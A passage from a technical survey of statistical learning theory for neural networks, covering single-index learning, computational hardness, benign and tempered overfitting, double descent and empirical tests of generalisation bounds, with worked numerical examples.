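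The average of YᵢXᵢ gives no information about the direction w if the mean slope of h is zero. For example, if h(z) = z³ − 3z, the responses are uncorrelated with every polynomial in X of degree 2 or less. The lowest degree at which a correlation appears is called the information exponent of h, and it is 3 in this example. Earlier guarantees for gradient training required the number of examples to grow as a power of d, with a larger power for a larger information exponent. Lee and colleagues proved in 2024 that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial single-index target from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the fewest that any method could use. Their algorithm uses each batch of examples more than once. The second gradient on the same example depends on Yᵢ² as well as Yᵢ, and Yᵢ² can be correlated with polynomials of lower degree. In the example above, with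 z = w·X and no noise, the average of Y(z² − 1) is zero but the average of Y²(z² − 1) is 36.

Targets that depend on a few directions behave similarly. Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that two-stage training can learn suitable polynomials of degree k in q directions from about d²q + dq^k examples. With d = 100, q = 2 and k = 4 this is about 22,000, whereas d^k is 100 million. For targets with many directions of unequal importance, *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) finds that a simple spectral method recovers the directions at the best possible rate, and that fitting the output layer afterwards adds no statistical difficulty. The spectral method can also be read as gradient descent with a very small step size on a modified loss.

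Yang and Li study general polynomials of degree k on the sphere, which need not have any special directions. They project each gradient step onto the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and prove an excess risk of order d^k/n, the minimax rate, once n is at least of order d^(2k). For d = 10 and k = 2, reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, compared with about a million under an earlier guarantee.

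Yang and Li exaggerate when they describe their method as feature learning. The kernel is fixed, and for d = 10 and k = 2 the target is a weighted sum of 65 known functions, which ordinary least squares could fit directly. With 10,000 examples the theorem requires a width of about 3 × 10^27, and no hidden unit's weights move by more than about 10^(−12), up to constants. The projection supplies the right features because someone has chosen its dimension to match the target's degree. If the degree is unknown, a second algorithm can select it from the training error, provided none of the target's coefficients is too small.

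### Computational barriers

Some composite targets are easy for an exact empirical risk minimiser to learn but practically impossible for gradient descent. Suppose the input is 64 independent random signs, +1 or −1, and f0 is the product of an unknown subset of them. A binary tree with 63 components can compute this product, where each component either multiplies two numbers or passes one of them on. The target therefore belongs to the composition class with very smooth components of two variables.

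Each entry of the gradient is an average of terms (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)g(Xᵢ), where g is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight. On fresh data, f0 affects this average only through its correlation with g. Products of different subsets are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of g with all 2^64 possible targets add up to at most the mean square of g. If that mean square is 1, the squared correlation with a typical target is at most 2^(−64). The sampling error in the average has a variance of about 1/n, so the correlation is too small to detect until n reaches about 2^64, or 2 × 10^19. A search through all the subsets would need only slightly more than 64 noise-free examples, but it would have to check up to 2^64 candidates. Reusing the examples does not help as it did for single-index targets, because the square of a ±1 response is always 1.

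A statistical-query method learns only from averages of limited accuracy, and this argument is the simplest lower bound for such methods. It does not rule out every algorithm. Without noise, solving a system of linear equations finds the subset quickly, but with noise no efficient method is known. In a related result, Goel and colleagues proved in 2020 that gradient descent on the squared loss cannot learn every target network with one hidden layer in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian. Restricting the target can make the problem tractable, and *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) concerns the case where all output weights are positive.

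Low intrinsic dimension alone does not remove the barrier. Kiani, Wang and Weber proved in 2024 that learning networks remains hard when the inputs lie on a manifold of bounded curvature, but becomes feasible if the manifold's volume is also limited. For example, a gently rounded curve can pass close to every corner of a 64-dimensional cube, so the products of signs can be represented as functions on a one-dimensional manifold. Such a curve is about 2^64 units long. If it were short, a modest sample would cover it densely and nearest neighbours would be enough.

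Some hardness theorems matter less for overparameterised networks than they seem to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes proper learning, in which the answer must be a network of the same form as the target, from improper learning, in which any good predictor will do. Finding a small network that fits the data can be intractable even when a larger one would be easy to train. The argument about products of signs, however, applies to networks of every size, because it depends only on how much information each gradient gives about the target.

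### Composition rates for ordinary training

Deep compositions would be much easier to learn if the training data included intermediate answers. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent learns hierarchies of any depth from polynomially many examples when it trains a residual network layer by layer. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to the output of the previous one. The theorem concerns classification. Every training example comes with all its labels, from simple ones such as "curved line" to complex ones such as "car", and each complex label is a simple function of simpler ones. The data need not indicate which labels are simple. Daniely argues that the internet provides this kind of supervision at huge scale, but acknowledges that examples usually carry only one of their labels. The same targets are probably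 intractable to learn from the final label alone, because the hierarchy could compute a cryptographic function.

In nonparametric regression, the only output observed is the final response Y. Kohler and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that nobody knows whether gradient descent achieves the composition rates in this setting, unless the network or the number of steps grows exponentially with n. The closest result in their series is for sums of functions that each depend on only d* of the inputs. For β = 1/2, the trained networks come close to the rate n^(−1/(1+d*)), but such a sum has only one level of unknown functions. Active research on deeper targets includes *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) and *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026). None of the theorems described here gives the rate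 φ_n for ordinary training of a deep network over the whole composition class.

For a fixed number of inputs, 2^64 is only a constant, so gradient descent might attain the exponent in φ_n for every composition, including products of signs. But the constant multiplying φ_n would almost certainly have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which would make the guarantee vacuous at any realistic sample size. A useful theorem would have to exclude targets like such products. It could require, as in staircase functions, that each component affect the responses in a way the gradient can detect before the network has learned the later components.

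## Networks that fit noisy data exactly

The minimax guarantees for trained networks apply when training stops early, while the training error is still close to σ². Practitioners often train a large network for longer, until it fits every response exactly, including the noise. Uniform convergence cannot give a bound below 2σ² for such a network, so a better guarantee has to depend on which interpolating function training selects.

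*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by what happens to the excess risk as the sample size n grows. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk falls to zero, tempered if it settles at a positive, finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. In classification, catastrophic means no better than random guessing. Other papers call overfitting harmful whenever the excess risk stays above a positive constant, which covers both tempered and catastrophic overfitting.

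One simple interpolating method predicts the response at x with a weighted average of all n training responses, where Yᵢ has weight 1/‖x − Xᵢ‖^a. The weight becomes infinite as x approaches Xᵢ, so the average passes through every training response. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) shows that, in classification, this method can overfit in all three ways, depending on a. If a is above the dimension d, the few closest inputs dominate and the prediction copies their noise. If a is below d, the many distant inputs dominate and the prediction is close to a broad average, even where f0 is far from that average.

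At a = d, each doubling of the distance adds about the same total weight, so the nearest input's share shrinks as n grows. By a rough calculation, the noise then adds about σ²/log n to the excess risk. The overfitting is benign because this term tends to zero, but the term is still about 0.07σ² at a million examples. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov in which similar averages over a suitable neighbourhood interpolate and still attain the optimal nonparametric rate. An interpolating method can therefore reach the minimax rate even in low dimensions, but few methods do.

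### Minimum-norm linear regression

In the kernel regime, a wide network is effectively a linear model. If its output starts at zero, gradient descent leads to the solution that fits the data exactly with the smallest change in the weights. Minimum-norm linear regression is therefore a natural first case to study.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculate the exact risk when f0(x) = w·x and the inputs consist of p independent standard normal variables. The expected excess risk is

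σ²p/(n − p − 1) if p ≤ n − 2, and

‖w‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p ≥ n + 2.

It is infinite in between. The first part of the second formula is the signal that the method misses. Minimum-norm coefficients lie in the space that the n training inputs span, and on average this space captures only a fraction n/p of the squared length of w.

The noise part has a geometric explanation. Suppose that only the i-th response contains noise, ξᵢ. To fit it, the method adds to its coefficients the shortest vector that is orthogonal to the other n − 1 inputs and has a dot product of ξᵢ with Xᵢ. This vector has length |ξᵢ|/D, where D is the distance from Xᵢ to the span of the other inputs. D² has a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom, so the mean of 1/D² is 1/(p − n − 1). For these inputs, a coefficient error of length ℓ adds ℓ² to the excess risk, so n independent noise terms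 together add σ²n/(p − n − 1) on average. With n = 100, the average of D² is 11 at p = 110 and 901 at p = 1,000, so the larger model can fit the same noise with a much smaller change to its coefficients.

The table gives the results for n = 100, σ² = 1 and ‖w‖² = 5.

| Variables p | Error from noise | Error from missed signal | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
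| 110 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

At p = 1,000 the noise adds almost no error, but the method has learned only a tenth of the signal. Its excess risk is 4.6, barely better than the 5 from always predicting zero. If ‖w‖² were 1, the excess risk would be 1.01, slightly worse than predicting zero.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) compares interpolation with ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the coefficient vector. For inputs like these, in the limit where n and p grow in proportion, ridge regression with the best penalty has lower risk than interpolation at every ratio p/n.

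Extra variables can still help if a smaller model would leave out part of the signal. In an example by Belkin, Hsu and Xu, f0 depends on 100 variables, n is 40, ‖w‖² is 1 and σ² is 0.04. If a model uses at most 38 variables chosen at random, their formula gives an excess risk of at least 1, so the best of these models uses no variables. Using all 100 interpolates the data and lowers the excess risk to 0.63, but this is a good choice here only for someone who cannot tell which variables matter. If the squared coefficients fall like 1/j², someone who knows their order can reach about 0.08 with a regression on the 14 most important variables.

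### Why many weak directions absorb noise

In the isotropic example, the same directions spread out both the noise and the signal. Benign overfitting needs inputs that vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the signal, and weakly in very many others.

Suppose the inputs have ten strong directions with variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001, f0 depends only on the strong ones, and there are 1,000 training examples. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, but the weak parts of two different inputs have a dot product of only about 0.03. The method can therefore correct its prediction at each training input almost separately, by adding a small multiple of that input's weak part to the coefficients. A correction of 1 at a training input changes the prediction at a fresh input by about 0.003. The 1,000 corrections add a total of about 0.01σ² to the excess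 risk, and estimating the ten strong coefficients adds another 0.01σ².

The minimum-norm rule also shrinks the strong coefficients by about 1 per cent. The fitted function is in effect a ridge regression on the strong directions, with a penalty of 10, plus a term that removes the remaining training errors and is nearly zero at new inputs.

The theorem of Bartlett, Long and colleagues covers general patterns of variation. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks measure how many comparable directions remain after the first k:

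r_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …)² / (λ_(k+1)² + λ_(k+2)² + …)

If m directions with equal variance remain, both ranks equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. As long as k* is below a fixed fraction of n, the noise adds an amount of order

σ² × (k*/n + n/R_k*)

to the expected excess risk, with matching upper and lower bounds up to constants. If k* is larger, the excess risk is at least a constant fraction of σ². The k* strong directions behave as in ordinary regression, and the noise spreads over the other R_k*.

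The error in the signal is at most of order ‖w‖²λ₁√(r₀/n) when r₀ is below n. In the example, r₀ is 20 and this expression equals 0.14‖w‖², whereas 1 per cent shrinkage adds an error of only about 0.0001‖w‖². The theorem describes the noise term much more precisely than the signal term.

Benign overfitting thus requires r₀ to be small compared with n and R_k* to be large compared with n. In an infinite-dimensional space, if the variances do not change with n, very few sequences of variances satisfy both conditions. The sequence 1/(k log²k) does, but 1/k^a does not for any a > 1. Even with 1/(k log²k), the error from noise falls only like 1/log n. If the dimension is finite but grows faster than n, many more sequences work, including rapidly falling variances with a small constant added to each.

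These results concern the Euclidean norm, which gradient descent on a linear model tends to keep small. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies other norms and finds that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can lead to very different results, even for the well-studied norm that sums the absolute values of the coefficients. The theorem by Bartlett, Long and colleagues also assumes that the coordinates along the principal directions are independent after rescaling. The features of a neural tangent kernel don't satisfy this assumption, so the theorem does not apply directly even to networks in the kernel regime.

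### Double descent

In the linear example, the error from noise rises as p approaches n and falls again beyond it. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, 2018) named this pattern double descent and argued that it occurs across many methods. They fitted linear models to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using random waves as features. The test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability, and then fell below that of the best smaller model. The length of the coefficient vector also peaked there and then fell.

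Their explanation is that a larger class contains smoother functions that fit the same data. In a one-variable illustration with ten points, the fitted coefficients had a scaled length of 695 with 40 random ReLU features and 159 with 4,000. They also trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digit images. The peak came near 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), which is the number of examples times the ten outputs. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the peak to much earlier work on minimum-norm linear classifiers.

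*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) tested modern architectures. The main experiment used 18-layer residual networks of varying width, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The researchers gave 15 per cent of the training images a random wrong label and trained every network for 4,000 passes through the data. Test error peaked at the width where the networks could only just fit the training set, and fell again for wider networks. With no added label noise, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, but a peak remained on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

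They also varied the length of training. With large enough networks and noisy labels, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the whole training set, and then fell again. To describe both effects, they define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error near zero. They hypothesise that added complexity may raise test error when this number is close to n and lowers it otherwise. The hypothesis is hard to refute because they have no principled definition of "near zero" and do not know how wide the critical range is.

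Near the threshold, more data can make predictions worse. Some of their translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. The linear formula predicts the same effect. With 200 variables and σ² = 1, going from 100 to 190 examples raises the error due to noise from 1.0 to 21, because the method has hardly any freedom in how it fits 190 examples.

Not every experiment shows a peak. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the error usually kept falling as networks grew, and that double descent appeared when noise was added to the training labels. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a peak at the interpolation threshold in image-generating networks too.

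### Is the number of parameters the right scale?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the non-neural examples of double descent do not contradict the classical U-shaped curve. In Belkin and colleagues' decision-tree experiment, the parameter count grows first by adding leaves to a single tree and then, once that tree can grow no further, by averaging more trees. The second descent begins exactly at this switch. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier or later.

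In linear regression, the switch is less obvious. When p exceeds n, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to ordinary least squares on n combinations of the p features, and these combinations depend only on the inputs. Adding features improves the combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

They therefore replace the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Each method predicts with a weighted sum of the training responses, and the effective number is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a set of inputs. For fresh inputs in the isotropic example, this equals n/σ² times the error from noise. The effective number is then 102 at p = 50, 1,000 at p = 90, 1,111 at p = 110 and 11 at p = 1,000. By this measure, the largest model is the simplest, and it misses most of the signal, as a very simple model would.

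This resolves the apparent conflict with classical statistics but has limited predictive value, because the effective number is proportional to the error from noise in such cases and so must fall whenever that error falls. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) uses a different measure and still finds double descent for random Fourier features, random forests and linear regression. But it suggests that the second descent may be an artefact for the small neural networks trained on handwritten digits, because the experimenters changed how they initialised the weights at the point where that descent begins.

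Curth and colleagues deliberately exclude deep networks. According to *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), no existing framework directly explains double descent in full generality. A second descent does not show that overfitting is benign, since the error may fall with width and still approach a level well above the minimum as n grows.

### Smooth interpolation fails in fixed dimension

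The linear examples let the number of variables grow with n. Minimax theory usually keeps d fixed, which makes benign interpolation much harder. Neighbouring training inputs spread over a d-dimensional cube are typically about n^(-1/d) apart. An interpolating function is off by about σ at a typical training input. If it varies smoothly on the scale of the gaps, it is off by a similar amount throughout a ball around that input with radius about n^(-1/d) and volume about 1/n. The n balls fill a constant fraction of the cube, so the excess risk remains a constant fraction of σ² however large n is.

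Rakhlin and Zhai proved in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018) that minimum-norm interpolation with the Laplace kernel e^(−‖x−x′‖/h) is inconsistent in any fixed odd dimension. According to *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025), Buchholz extended this result to every fixed dimension d and to kernels whose norm measures derivatives up to an order between d/2 and 3d/4. Beaglehole and colleagues prove in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) that, for a broad family of kernels, interpolation remains inconsistent whatever the bandwidth h, even if it is chosen using the data.

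Fitting noise can be harmful even when the fit is not exact. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, consider any function whose training error is below the noise variance σ² by a fixed fraction and whose norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolant's. For kernels in Buchholz's range, the excess risk of such a function stays above a constant times σ². They extend the result to the neural tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, with inputs on part of a sphere. In the kernel regime, training until the network has fitted even a tenth of the noise variance therefore prevents the excess risk from ever reaching zero. The theorem does not cover networks that learn features.

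In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) study interpolation without a kernel. They measure smoothness by the average size of a function's derivatives, in a range of norms, and consider every interpolating function whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible. The excess risk again stays above a positive constant. For functions of three variables with two square-integrable derivatives, this constant is proportional to 1/γ⁶, so allowing twice the minimum norm weakens the lower bound by a factor of 64. Preferring smooth functions is therefore not enough to make interpolation benign, and a rough function might do better.

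### Spikes that interpolate without doing harm

An interpolating function can avoid this damage by following f0 almost everywhere and jumping to the noisy response only close to each training input. In two dimensions, 10,000 examples are about 0.01 apart. Spikes one tenth as wide as this spacing cover about 1 per cent of the area and add about 0.01σ² to the excess risk. With σ = 1, their slopes have to be about 1,000.

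Haas and colleagues build such functions by adding two kernels. The first, K, is smooth, and the second is a spike of height ρ that falls almost to zero over a distance much smaller than the gaps between inputs. On the training set, the spike adds ρ to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere, so the matrix is approximately K + ρI, as in ridge regression with penalty ρ. Away from the training inputs, the interpolating function therefore predicts almost exactly as ridge regression does, and it attains the optimal rate if the kernels change suitably with n. The weak directions in high-dimensional linear regression produce the same decomposition.

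For wide networks, the corresponding change adds a tiny, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the ReLU function. Haas and colleagues trained such a network, with one hidden layer, on a small dataset until it fit the data exactly, and it still predicted well. When they removed the sine wave from the trained network, the smooth part remained.

The construction proves that interpolation can be harmless, but gives no reason to interpolate. The height ρ acts as the ridge penalty and must be chosen to suit the noise, so the activation function still contains regularisation. The spikes also make the derivatives of the fitted function inaccurate. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* proves that minimum-norm kernel interpolation is always inconsistent in some norms slightly stronger than the average squared error, including norms that measure fractional derivatives.

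Narrow spikes make predictions worse if fresh inputs can coincide with training inputs. In *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well* (2019), Kohler and Krzyżak prove that gradient descent can bring suitable overparameterised networks to a very small training error, and that any estimator with a training error that small generalises badly for some distributions. Their result allows inputs that take only finitely many values. If n training inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from n points, about 37 per cent of fresh inputs drawn the same way match exactly one training input, where an interpolating network reproduces the noisy response. The excess risk is therefore at least about 0.37σ² at every n, whatever the network does elsewhere. This argument does not apply to continuous measurements, which almost never repeat exactly.

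Ordinary trained networks do not seem to form narrow spikes. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that large image classifiers predicted the wrong label smoothly and confidently in the region around a mislabelled training image. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), every interpolating classification method stores all of the label noise, but at fresh inputs benign methods express none of it and tempered methods express a fixed fraction.

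### Tempered overfitting in kernels and trained networks

How much the noise costs depends on the method. Mallinar and colleagues calculate the limit for minimum-norm kernel regression. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall like i^(-a) with a > 1, the excess risk approaches (a − 1)σ². For the Laplace kernel and ReLU neural tangent kernels on d-dimensional data, a is (d + 1)/d, so the excess risk approaches

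σ²/d.

This is 0.1σ² for ten dimensions and 0.03σ² for thirty. The Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues decay much faster, overfits catastrophically. Adding a fixed ridge penalty makes any of these kernels benign for targets that the kernel can represent.

The calculation uses approximations from statistical physics that treat the eigenfunctions as random Gaussian variables. In one dimension, the formula gives an excess risk of σ², but a direct calculation gives 2σ²/3. As n grows, the Laplace kernel's fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring points. At a fraction t of the way between two points, the noise contributes a variance of ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages 2σ²/3 over t. So the formula correctly predicts tempered overfitting, but its constant can be 50% too high. Mallinar and colleagues note that the Gaussian assumption needs checking for each kernel.

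Their experiments with trained networks also suggest tempered overfitting. When they flipped some of the labels in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and trained wide residual networks to interpolation, the test error levelled off above zero as n grew, and it levelled off higher when the labels were noisier. In a similar experiment with images of house numbers, early stopping brought the error close to zero despite the noise.

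One regression experiment used the constant target f0 = 1, with noise variance σ² = 1 and inputs on a sphere. A network with four layers of 500 ReLU units came close to the correct function early in training. Once its training error fell below σ², its test error rose, then settled at a level that hardly depended on the sample size n. Such experiments are evidence against benign overfitting at these sample sizes, though they cannot establish a limit as n goes to infinity.

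The severity of overfitting also depends on the loss. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Joshi and colleagues that, for minimum-norm networks with one hidden layer and one input variable, overfitting is tempered when measured by absolute error on fresh inputs but catastrophic when measured by squared error. Two inputs very close together can force a steep slope, and squaring gives any resulting overshoot much more weight.

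*Deep lifts* (2026) proves an error bound for deep networks that interpolate regression data with corrupted responses. If a fraction ε of the responses is corrupted, the bound levels off at about Wε, up to logarithmic factors, where W is the network's width. One would expect a bound proportional to the noise if overfitting is tempered. But with a width of 1,000 and 0.1 per cent of responses corrupted, Wε is 1, so the bound is informative only for narrow networks or almost clean data.

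### How close the benign cases are to practice

High-dimensional theorems for neural networks often require far more variables than real data have. Karhadkar and colleagues describe a result by Kornowski and colleagues in which networks with one hidden layer overfit benignly once the number of input variables exceeds about n² log n. For CIFAR-10, where n is 50,000 training images, this is about 27 billion variables, ignoring constants, but each image has only 3,072. Kornowski and colleagues find only tempered overfitting in one dimension. The theorem for linear regression needs fewer dimensions, since the number of weak directions only has to be large compared with n, but nobody has shown that the features of a trained deep network meet its other conditions.

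Low noise is a more realistic explanation for much of the success of interpolating networks. Tempered overfitting adds excess risk proportional to σ², so it does little damage when nearly all labels are correct. With σ² = 0.01 and thirty-dimensional data, the kernel formula gives an excess risk of about 0.0003, so interpolation is almost harmless, though not benign in the technical sense. With σ² = 1, the same formula gives 0.03, which would matter if the target were 0.01.

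This theory does not cover some large models, including many language models, because they do not interpolate. Belkin and colleagues made a similar point about image recognition in 2018. By their rule of thumb, interpolating ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, more than many networks for that dataset had at the time.

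## Tests of generalisation bounds on real networks

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a trained network's error on fresh data. Researchers can calculate the bound for a real network and compare it with the test error, or vary the training and check whether the two change together. Nearly all of these experiments concern image classification, where the error is the proportion of wrong labels, so they bear on regression only indirectly. A network can minimise that proportion and still estimate f0 poorly. For example, suppose there are two classes, coded as +1 and −1, and the label is +1 with probability 0.9 at every input. Then f0 is 0.8 everywhere. A network that always returns 0.1 has the right sign, so no classifier makes fewer mistakes, but its excess risk is (0.8 − 0.1)² = 0.49.

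### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on the true labels and then, with the same settings, on random labels. The table gives accuracies without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

| Network and data | True labels: training, test | Random labels: training, test |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 85.8% | 100%, 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 76.1% | 99.8%, 9.9% |
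| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 50.5% | 99.3%, 10.6% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5%, 59.8% | 95.2%, 0.1% |

The CIFAR-10 networks had 1.2 to 1.6 million parameters, at least 24 for each of the 50,000 training images. They took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones, and they also fitted images made of random pixels.

The experiment rules out any explanation that relies only on quantities that stay the same when the labels change, chiefly the capacity of the whole class of functions the architecture can compute. A class that can fit random two-class labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, its largest possible value, so uniform convergence over the whole class gives a vacuous bound. Uniform stability also fails, because it measures how far replacing one training example can change the predictions in the worst case over all datasets,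 and so does not depend on the actual labels. Explicit regularisation does not explain generalisation either, since turning off weight decay and random cropping lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.1 to 85.8 per cent.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if training explored only a small, simple part of the class, the networks would have had a high training error on random labels. The outcome of training could still depend on the labels, so that training finds a simple function when one fits and a complicated one otherwise. The size of the weights, for example, could differ between the two cases. Zhang and colleagues found a reason for caution about explanations based on size. A minimum-norm kernel method had a test error of 1.2 per cent on handwritten digits and a norm of about 220. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the error halved but the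 norm rose to 390.

The argument against capacity carries over to regression, because the paper's two-layer construction fits arbitrary real-valued responses as well as labels.

### Norm bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on n images of handwritten digits, for various n, and stopped when the network classified 99 per cent of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell like n^(-0.43). The networks' distance from their starting weights grew at least like n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector) grew like n. Two leading bounds that contain these quantities grew like n^0.68. With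 16 times as much data, the test error was therefore about 3.3 times smaller and the bounds about 6.6 times larger.

These runs updated the weights after every image. The bounds performed better with larger batches, so the exact exponents are specific to this setting. But a bound that rises while the error falls cannot explain why the error falls, even if it correctly describes the effect of width.

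### How uniform convergence can fail completely

Nagarajan and Kolter construct a linear classifier for which uniform convergence fails even when it is applied only to the models that training produces.

Each input consists of a short signal part s and a long noise part z. The signal is s = 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier v·s + w·z starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label:

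v = 2nu and w = Σ yᵢzᵢ.

On a fresh input, the signal contributes v·s = 4y, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). The classifier is wrong only when the noise outweighs the signal. If D is 1,024 times n, the standard deviation is about 1 and this happens for about 3 inputs in 100,000.

For each training input, w contains the term yᵢzᵢ, so the noise part adds about 32yᵢ to the output. The output is then about 36yᵢ, and the training error is zero. Reversing the sign of the noise part in every training input, while keeping the labels, changes the output to about 4yᵢ − 32yᵢ = −28yᵢ, so the classifier is wrong on every example in the reversed dataset.

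Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. Uniform convergence bounds may exclude a small proportion of untypical datasets, but excluding one dataset from every such pair would remove half of them. Some typical dataset therefore remains on which a classifier with a true error near zero misclassifies every example. This means the bound on the gap between training error and true error cannot be much below 1, even though every classifier considered has a true error near zero.

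The problem arises because the error on the reversed dataset is far higher than the true error. A useful guarantee only has to rule out a dataset error far lower than the true error, so a purely one-sided argument might avoid this problem. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that existing methods do not, including some usually stated as one-sided.

They found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 ReLU units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. The test error fell like n^(-0.5), where n is the number of training examples. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that training generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points. The experiment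 supports this for one artificial task, but does not show that networks trained on photographs behave the same way.

### A partial defence of uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if one applies it to a different predictor. They compare the trained predictor f̂ with a surrogate g that depends less on the details of the data, and they split the gap into three parts:

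R(f̂) − Rₙ(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(g)] + [R(g) − Rₙ(g)] + [Rₙ(g) − Rₙ(f̂)].

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence, and only over the possible surrogates.

Their main example is minimum-norm linear regression with squared loss, so both the failure and the repair apply directly to regression. They prove that any class likely to contain the interpolating solution has an expected largest gap that keeps exceeding 1.5σ². Because the interpolating solution has no training error, the resulting bound on its excess risk cannot settle below 0.5σ², even when the true excess risk tends to zero.

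The surrogate is the minimum-norm solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the responses. Under Bartlett and colleagues' conditions for benign overfitting, the largest gap over all such surrogates tends to zero. The surrogate's training error is about σ², which accounts for the unavoidable part of the risk. The first part of the sum, the harm done by fitting the noise, still requires the direct calculation that Bartlett and colleagues had already made.

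In another example, the inputs are strings of 100 bits, and the classifier is wrong only on the strings made by flipping every bit of one of its 1,000 training inputs. A new input is almost never one of these flipped strings, but a dataset of them is as likely to be drawn as the training set. The surrogate averages the classifier's predictions over random redraws of the first 20 bits of each training input, and the theorem then gives an upper bound of about 1.4 per cent on the expected error.

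So uniform convergence can still be useful despite Nagarajan and Kolter's result, but someone has to find a suitable surrogate. The surrogate for regression requires knowing f0, so nobody can calculate it from data. Negrea and colleagues do not construct a surrogate for a deep network trained in the ordinary way.

### Comparing forty measures

A bound can be far too large and still correctly rank networks by how well they generalise. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well 40 measures do this, some from theorems and some from experiments. Their main collection of CIFAR-10 networks covers 2,187 settings, using three values for each of seven choices: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained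 more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each one at about the same low training loss, because differences in that loss would otherwise have predicted part of the result.

A measure's score is its rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which is the test error minus the training error. The score is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it ranks every pair incorrectly. The controlled score compares only networks that differ in a single choice, then averages the results.

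| Measure | Overall score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Path norm, which combines weights along each route through the network | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |

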